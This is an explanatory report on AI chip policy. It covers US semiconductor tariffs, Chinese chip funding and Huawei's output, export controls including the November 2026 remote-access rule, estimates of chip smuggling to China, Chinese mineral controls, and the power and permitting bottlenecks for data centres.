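Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the US president tax imports on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. Trump used it to impose a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January 2026. The legal text, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites a finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, but it exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and several other uses.

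Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely tariff-free. The full tariff on all of them would have been $35.8 billion.

The tariff mainly affects chips that do not stay in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. These chips include Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 Trump had said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government can collect that share through an import duty if the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration used a tariff.

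Such a tariff gives companies little reason to build in America, but the threat of a wider one might persuade them to. The January text outlines a second phase that would bring broader duties, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the country would not pay tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

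A trade deal with Taiwan announced in January 2026 gives an idea of how this relief would work. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying Section 232 duties. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free. The government need not spend anything on the plant if the company believes the tariff will come.

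The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but it was still unpublished in late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. On 25 November the administration proposed separate tariffs on countries that it accuses of overproduction. The proposed tariffs exclude semiconductors, which Section 232 already covers, and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026) in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

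Cloud companies have lobbied hard to keep the exemption. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres. It estimates that the tariff would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. The CCIA's June estimate was $90 billion a year, but that assumed smaller building plans and covered an earlier period.

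The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful because CCIA also says that suppliers cannot keep up with demand. If so, other American buyers might take many of the servers that one company could no longer afford, and suppliers might absorb part of the tariff. Some data centres would probably still move abroad, where the same servers would be cheaper.

### China's chip funds and what Huawei can make

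China relies more on state shareholdings. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, mainly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies. The total of 687 billion yuan, nearly $100 billion, is more than twice what the CHIPS Act set aside for plants. But the Big Fund buys shares it hopes to sell at a profit, whereas American companies normally keep their grants. The total leaves out local governments' funds, tax breaks and cheap land.

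Some of this funding has had serious problems. A planned foundry in Wuhan, with local government backing and a budget of over 120 billion yuan, collapsed before starting production. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers. Other investments went to companies that are now very important, including SMIC, China's largest foundry and the main manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

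The Chinese government also helps these companies find customers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Buyers bear much of the risk of this policy, because they are limited to the chips that Huawei and its Chinese competitors can supply.

China's output of AI chips is uncertain. SMIC's total capacity passed the equivalent of a million eight-inch wafers a month in the third quarter of 2025, but most of it is for less advanced chips, and SMIC does not publish its output of AI processors. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 805,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million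 processors across the whole Ascend range.

The figures differ partly because analysts count different things. A 910C contains two processors, so 1.6 million processors could mean as few as 800,000 accelerators. Outside estimates also suggest that Huawei had obtained two to three million processors that TSMC made before TSMC discovered where they were going. An analyst who includes accelerators assembled from this stock will get a much higher number than one who counts only what SMIC can manufacture.

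Small differences in assumptions also have large effects on estimates of Huawei's output. If a wafer holds 80 processors, 20 per cent of them work and SMIC devotes 3,000 wafers a month to Ascend chips, Huawei gets 576,000 working processors a year, enough for 288,000 accelerators with two processors each. With 5,000 wafers a month and a yield of 30 per cent, it gets enough for 720,000 accelerators. SMIC prints the chips without EUV, which takes more steps and makes its yield hard for outsiders to estimate. Huawei also needs HBM, and analysts disagree about how much it stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024.

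Motives may matter too, since Kessler was defending the controls meant to limit Huawei's output, and Huawei has good reason to persuade customers that it can deliver. Even the lower estimates are evidence that China can make AI accelerators in quantity, though neither Huawei nor SMIC discloses the cost.

### New capacity, subsidy races and political favours

Supporters of subsidies can point to working plants in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan. Japan offered TSMC up to 476 billion yen for the Kumamoto plant, which began volume production in late 2024, less than three years after construction started. Europe has made less progress. Its Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20 per cent of the world market by 2030, but in April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of 11.7 per cent, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. Intel cancelled a plant in Germany in July 2025 despite a promise of about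 €10 billion in subsidies. Subsidies seem to work best for companies that already have the technology and the customers.

Critics argue that TSMC would have expanded without public money or tariff threats. The company had a gross margin of 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to invest at least $60 billion over the year. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed its larger Arizona plan to customer demand as well as government support. These policies have therefore probably changed where TSMC builds more than how much it builds.

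This is also why governments can end up bidding against each other. Suppose a company needs $2 billion in support to make a plant worthwhile, and two countries each bid $5 billion. The company gets $3 billion more than it needed, and the world gets no more chips than it would have for $2 billion.

A government worried about Taiwan, however, supports plants because of where they are. They are insurance, and nobody can measure the benefit unless supply is cut off. If support costs $10 billion a year and the plants would save the economy $200 billion in a crisis, they are worth the money if the chance of a crisis is above 5 per cent a year. People who disagree about the CHIPS Act often disagree about that probability, or about how much a plant in Arizona would help without Taiwanese packaging. When TSMC made its first Blackwell wafer there for Nvidia in October 2025, the processors still had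 to go to Taiwan for packaging.

The risk of political favouritism is easier to document. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a firm the means and motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market. In Intel's case, the pressure came from the government. But the government now also has a financial incentive to favour Intel, because each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of its stake. An official deciding which companies to exempt from a chip tariff has to disregard that gain to be impartial.

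Marciniak argues that public support for AI infrastructure needs transparent cost-benefit analysis and rules on who pays for the extra infrastructure a project requires. The same standard could apply to chip plants. Intel and the government announced their deal eleven days after Trump met Tan, which left little time for such an analysis.

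## How governments control who may buy or rent AI chips

An export control is a law requiring a licence before listed goods may go to certain countries or users. A government can use one to cut off a buyer in a day, whereas a subsidised chip plant takes years to supply anyone. The United States has used export controls since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI accelerators out of China. In November 2026 it extended them to Chinese companies that rent accelerators in other countries.

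### Why chips are easier to control than software

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who obtains it can make more copies at almost no cost. Data and algorithms are just as easy to copy. A chip, however, can be in only one place, and anyone who wants another has to get it from a factory.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through compute. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of accelerators in buildings that draw a lot of power. Accelerators are excludable, meaning that a government can keep them from particular users. They are quantifiable, since officials can count them and know how fast each one is. Finally, so few companies can make them that a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of suppliers.

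With these advantages, a government could find out who is building powerful AI, influence who gets to build it and enforce rules against dangerous projects. The paper's proposals include keeping an international register of AI chips and adding hardware that would let officials restrict a chip remotely. The co-authors disagree about which proposals are desirable, and they warn that careless controls could invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power.

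These controls work better for large clusters than for individual chips, because a data centre with 10,000 accelerators is harder to hide than a server with eight, which fits on a pallet. A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. Officials also have to decide which aspects of a chip's performance to measure, and designers can then improve the others. American officials have run into all of these problems.

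### How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without entering the United States. US law can still apply to goods made abroad in two main ways. A content test normally covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

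Suppose a company in Singapore designs an accelerator, TSMC manufactures it, and a data centre in Beijing wants to buy it for $10,000. The chip contains $500 worth of American parts, so the content test does not apply. But TSMC made it with American machines, and the designer probably used software from Cadence or Synopsys. So if the chip is fast enough to be on the US control list, the Singaporean company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, even though none of the three companies is American.

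Foreign companies comply because the US government could fine them or cut them off from American technology. TSMC, for example, could not run its advanced plants for long without American equipment and servicing. This is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described.

BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's processors. In 2022 BIS wrote versions for advanced chips and supercomputers, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) added more for chipmaking equipment. However, the rule's effectiveness depends on manufacturers knowing their customers. TSMC later made millions of processors without knowing they would go to Huawei, which was a serious failure.

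### From the first controls to a share of sales

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections, called the A800 and H800.

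A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the limit on connections and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = T × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The 2023 rules also extended the equipment controls from China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

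Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed approval. But TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal for inference, when a model is answering questions. The H20 reads its memory about 19 per cent faster than the H100, which BIS had banned from sale to China. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, found that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference and called for an immediate block on H20 shipments.

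In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could import chips fairly freely, and countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries each faced a limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could obtain more. The rule also covered the weights, or internal numbers, of the most advanced closed models.

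In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis expected the rule to threaten large projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East. It doubted that total chip shipments would fall much, because American hyperscalers could take over many of the orders. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These predictions were never tested, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

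The new administration's policy on China changed several times. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for sales of the H20. In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying H20s.

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, in return for a 25 per cent share. The government planned to collect this through the import duty described earlier. Under the rule that followed in January, BIS reviews each licence application case by case, whereas before it presumed it would refuse, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a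 second.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Licence review for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Sellers must also keep the volume they send to China below half of what they sell to American customers. According to the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. These conditions are hard to enforce once the chips arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that owners can move chips after import, that shell companies can hide the real user, and that China's policy of combining military and civilian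 technology makes the two harder to tell apart.

The government's 25 per cent share is hard to justify on security grounds. A payment to the US Treasury does not make an H200 less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip would not help the military, there is little reason to require a licence. The share has probably not raised much money either. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. At $30,000 each, the government's share would be about $300 million.

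### The rule of 19 November 2026

Without a licence, a Chinese company could not legally buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner. BIS had required a licence since 2023 for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the chips were going, and BIS (2026) repeated this in guidance on 31 May. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the rental exception to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

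The new rule keeps part of that opinion but controls the chips behind the service. BIS's press release (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation. The rule took effect on publication, with public comments to follow. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" throughout, as a presidential order now requires.

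The first part requires an exporter to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use its accelerators to provide a significant volume of compute to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers more than 20 countries, including China, and applies to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by failing to ask. BIS will consider each application individually.

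Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP. Using the figures in the table, that is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The B200s would fill fewer than five racks of 72. Either number is small for a company developing leading models. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. If 758 of them sustained 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take just over a year. A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred H100s without triggering the new control.

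Data centres cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings if the buildings share resources as a single system. They also cannot avoid it by importing chips for one customer and later renting them to another, because the change of use itself requires a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.

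The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a customer sees. A Chinese online retailer can therefore continue to rent thousands of accelerators for this purpose. But the same accelerators can train a language model, so someone, probably the cloud company, has to check what the retailer is running. This gives the cloud company a reason to monitor its customers much more closely.

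The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS can add countries to the list and threatens those that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

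The two parts overlap. These examples assume that each data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| Data centre | Customer | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, but it must report the sale |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese AI lab using 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Chinese AI lab using 1,000 H100s | Yes |
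| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Chinese AI lab using 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Chinese retailer's recommender system using 1,000 H100s | No |

The rules in the first two rows put Malaysian cloud companies at a disadvantage in their own country, because they have to wait for permission to buy chips that Amazon or Microsoft can install without waiting. SemiAnalysis expected the Diffusion Rule to cause much the same shift towards American hyperscalers.

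To prevent another case like Huawei's purchases from TSMC, a third part requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced processor they export is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers in countries that need a licence have fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Finally, the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

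The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Lawyers may also contest what the rule implies about earlier remote-access projects. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of those projects significant but contestable.

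Companies have reacted quickly all the same. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Banks have reportedly paused loans for such projects.

### How many restricted chips China gets

Researchers now have considerable evidence of AI chip diversion, but they disagree about the amount. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that a system weighing nearly two tons would not fit in anyone's pocket. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee quoted his denial after prosecutors charged three men in a smuggling case in March 2026.

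Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations and then allows for smuggling that nobody discovered. It assumes investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggled chips, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent.

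The estimated total depends more on the assumed detection rate than on any individual case. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators detected 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 520,000. At 10 per cent it would be 1.3 million, and at 80 per cent about 163,000.

The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use brokers. Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

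Two cases account for 89 per cent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia could find only 86,000 of them in a late-2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If all the Megaspeed chips are accounted for, the total in the documented allegations falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a board investigation into his conduct, including a relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

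Other estimates are in the same range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's market method also follows it closely.

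SemiAnalysis instead uses its own tracking of chip production and shipments. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The total computing capacity would be higher if many of the chips are newer than the H100. The estimate has no range, and most of the data behind it are available only to paying customers.

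Nanos and colleagues publish one part of the evidence, which comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Most trade statistics disagree to some extent, and the obvious reason here is that China records where a product was made, whereas Taiwan records where it is being sent. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely, so Nanos and colleagues look at the price. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost.

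The article values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight accelerators in each, that would be about 220,000 accelerators. The prices are persuasive evidence that many of these goods are AI servers. But prices cannot identify the chip model inside, and some servers could hold chips that BIS had licensed, so the article goes too far in calling the trade data "infallible".

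Physical records of individual chips are much rarer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement documents and found that universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and defence industry, bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The figures are still useful because they do not depend on guesses about detection rates.

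Penalties have been small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China. Applied Materials paid more than half of this, $252 million, in a single case about chipmaking machines.

None of these smuggling estimates includes overseas rental, which was generally legal until November. Megaspeed, for example, rented accelerators in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If Epoch AI is right that smuggling accounts for about a third of that compute, rental would be a smaller but still important source. The new rule can also restrict rental more easily than smuggling, because a large data centre in Malaysia has a known address and a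 power bill, which make it harder to hide than a smuggled server.

### China's control of minerals

The Chinese government can retaliate by withholding minerals. Exporters of gallium and germanium have needed its permission since August 2023. In December 2024, the day after the United States announced new controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and other products. Applicants must state who will use the material and for what, so the system also gives China information about foreign supply chains.

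Rare earths gave China strong bargaining power. Within weeks, magnet shortages interrupted production at some car plants. The United States had meanwhile restricted sales of chip design software to China, but lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences.

That September, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they owned at least half of, under what is known as the affiliates rule. China responded in October with its own version of the American rules on foreign-made goods. Manufacturers anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The usual American threshold for content is 25 per cent.

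In November 2025 the United States and China each suspended some export restrictions for a year. The United States suspended its affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China suspended its October measures and its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. It also agreed to issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, this would effectively remove some of the controls in place since 2023.

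China suspended its strictest measures but kept the licensing system. The suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026, and the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban on 27 November. Unless China extended the suspensions, both measures are back in force. Even if it did, buyers still need licences, which Chinese officials can delay or refuse.

China's controls on rare earths put pressure mostly on American industries other than AI. Carmakers and defence companies need rare earths constantly, whereas a data centre needs few once it is running. This may make the controls more effective, because the US government hears complaints from industries that gain nothing from keeping chips away from China.

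### The arguments for and against

The main aim of the controls is delay. Supporters do not need them to stop all smuggling, because smuggled chips are more expensive. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A developer with $1 billion could buy 25,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, but only 12,500 to 16,700 at smugglers' prices, without a warranty or reliable support. Controls on chipmaking equipment have also slowed China's own production. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC struggled to start production because of these controls, so Huawei depended on its stock of TSMC processors in 2024 and 2025.

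Having fewer chips limits how many models a Chinese company can train and how many people can use them, even if scarcity also makes developers more inventive, as Villasenor and other critics of these controls have argued. The effect on the quality of the models is harder to measure, since talent and algorithms also matter.

BIS justifies the November rule on military grounds, saying the same chips could help China develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, calls China America's "foremost enemy" and says the rule will help protect America's lead in AI.

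Many military uses, however, need few chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small, specialised military systems could escape controls on compute, and the purchases C4ADS found were of this size. Supporters of the controls can answer that the most capable general models need large clusters and are the most useful for cyberattacks across many targets. This argument supports limits on large clusters better than it supports a ban on individual chips.

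Export controls also reduce American companies' sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the government restricted the H20, a chip of which China had already bought almost $18 billion worth. Lower revenue leaves Nvidia less to spend on its next generation of chips. For now, sales to other customers offset part of the loss, because memory and packaging are in short supply and Nvidia can use them to make accelerators for those customers instead. This offset will be much smaller if supply catches up with demand, and it does not apply to chips that Nvidia designed for China and cannot easily sell elsewhere.

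Opponents also say that the controls speed up China's switch to domestic chips. If Chinese companies cannot rely on Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then gains the revenue and experience it needs to improve its chips. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is consistent with this. But China's chip funds date from 2014, well before the controls, and the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after the United States had allowed its sale again. Relaxing the controls might therefore not win back the customers Nvidia has lost, though it would give the remaining ones less reason to leave.

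The last objection is that the controls antagonise countries whose help the United States needs. The Diffusion Rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the group with limits on imports, and the European Commission protested. Malaysia now faces new restrictions after its companies built data centres that American rules allowed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement and had good reasons to. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, support some restrictions but think badly designed ones damage American interests.

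One reply is that countries can often negotiate. The December 2024 rules exempted equipment exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls, and Gulf states have made agreements with the United States for large supplies of chips. Buyers also currently have no equally good alternative to American designs. The exemption for US-headquartered companies is harder to defend to an ally. A large American cloud company may be less likely to smuggle its chips than an unknown firm with two employees, but the rule applies the same presumption to an established Malaysian or Singaporean company with a good record as it does to the unknown firm.

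## How data centres get land, power and permission

A company that keeps its accelerators in the United States needs a building with enough electricity to run them, though not an export licence. To get one, it has to deal with local councils, a utility, a grid operator and usually a state regulator, all of which move more slowly than the chip industry. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), American power plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had applied to connect to the grid a median of 4.8 years earlier, long enough for Nvidia to release two or three generations of chips.

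The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. The agency's November outlook puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Consumption would have to grow by more than 15 per cent a year to reach 1,000 TWh.

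### From an empty site to a working data centre

| Step | What the developer needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Land near a high-voltage line | The landowner, sometimes a local government |
| Planning consent | Zoning that allows a data centre | City council or county board, in some places voters |
| Grid connection | Engineering studies and room on the lines | Local utility and regional grid operator |
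| Power contract | A supply agreement at an approved rate | Utility and state utility commission |
| Cooling water | A supply and a place to discharge it | City water department, state environmental agency |
| Construction | Building permits, and air permits for generators | Building department, state or county air regulator |
| Chip delivery | Accelerators and, abroad, often a US export licence | Nvidia or another supplier, BIS |

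Developers pursue most of these steps at once because taking them in order would be too slow. A refusal at one step may change the project without ending it. In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell 290 acres near Tucson for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, then asked Tucson to annex the site so that the data centre could use the city's reclaimed water for cooling. Residents objected to the water and electricity the project would need, and in August the city council unanimously refused. Beale switched to a design that needs very little water and kept the site outside the city limits, where the council had no vote. State regulators approved the project's power agreement in December.

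The amount of water at stake follows from simple physics. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, and evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules. A 100-megawatt (MW) data centre that relied on evaporation alone would therefore need

100 MJ per second ÷ 2.4 MJ per kg ≈ 42 kg per second

or about 3.6 million litres (950,000 gallons) a day. Many sites need less because they can use outside air in cool weather. A closed-loop system recirculates its water and removes the heat with fans or chillers, but these usually take more electricity, so saving water can make the grid connection harder to get. Google accepted that exchange in Santiago, where it announced in 2024 that it would redesign its planned data centre around air cooling after an environmental court partly revoked its permission.

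### Why the grid has a queue

Before a utility connects a large customer, engineers check whether the existing lines and transformers could carry the extra load at peak demand, even if a major line failed. If not, the customer has to wait for the utility to build more. The result depends on who else is waiting. Suppose a substation has 1,000 MW to spare, and developers A, B and C apply in turn for 600, 400 and 500 MW. The engineers assume A and B will go ahead, so they tell C to wait five years for a new line. If A gives up a year later, C may no longer need the line, but the engineers have to repeat the check to find out.

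The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, studied applications one at a time until 2026. ERCOT (2026) explains that each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to expensive repeat studies. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a system designed for 40 to 50 projects was struggling with 225 new requests.

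The queue held 63 gigawatts (GW) of requests at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by the following November, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By April 2026 it had nearly doubled again. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's breakdown for that month:

| Status of large customers, April 2026 | GW | Share |
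|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

By August, requests for power in Texas had reached 474 GW, and about 90 per cent of the projects were data centres. The IEA's figure of 1,000 TWh a year for all the world's data centres combined is an average of 114 GW (1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours), about a quarter of the Texas total. Data centres request enough power for their peak demand, which is higher than their average, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Most of these projects will never be built in Texas. Many have no financing or tenant, and a developer unsure of one site may apply at several. Power plant developers behave similarly, and withdrew more than 750 GW of requests across the United States in 2025,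 according to an American Public Power Association summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data.

### Paying with time

Utilities generally charge regulated rates and cannot auction the next free megawatt to the highest bidder, so the queue rations compute by waiting time rather than price. The wait can be expensive. A hypothetical 100 MW data centre could run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Renting out each chip at $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026, would bring in nearly $1.5 billion a year, while electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $53 million. The owner would willingly pay double for power to open a year earlier, but a higher bid would not move the data centre up the queue.

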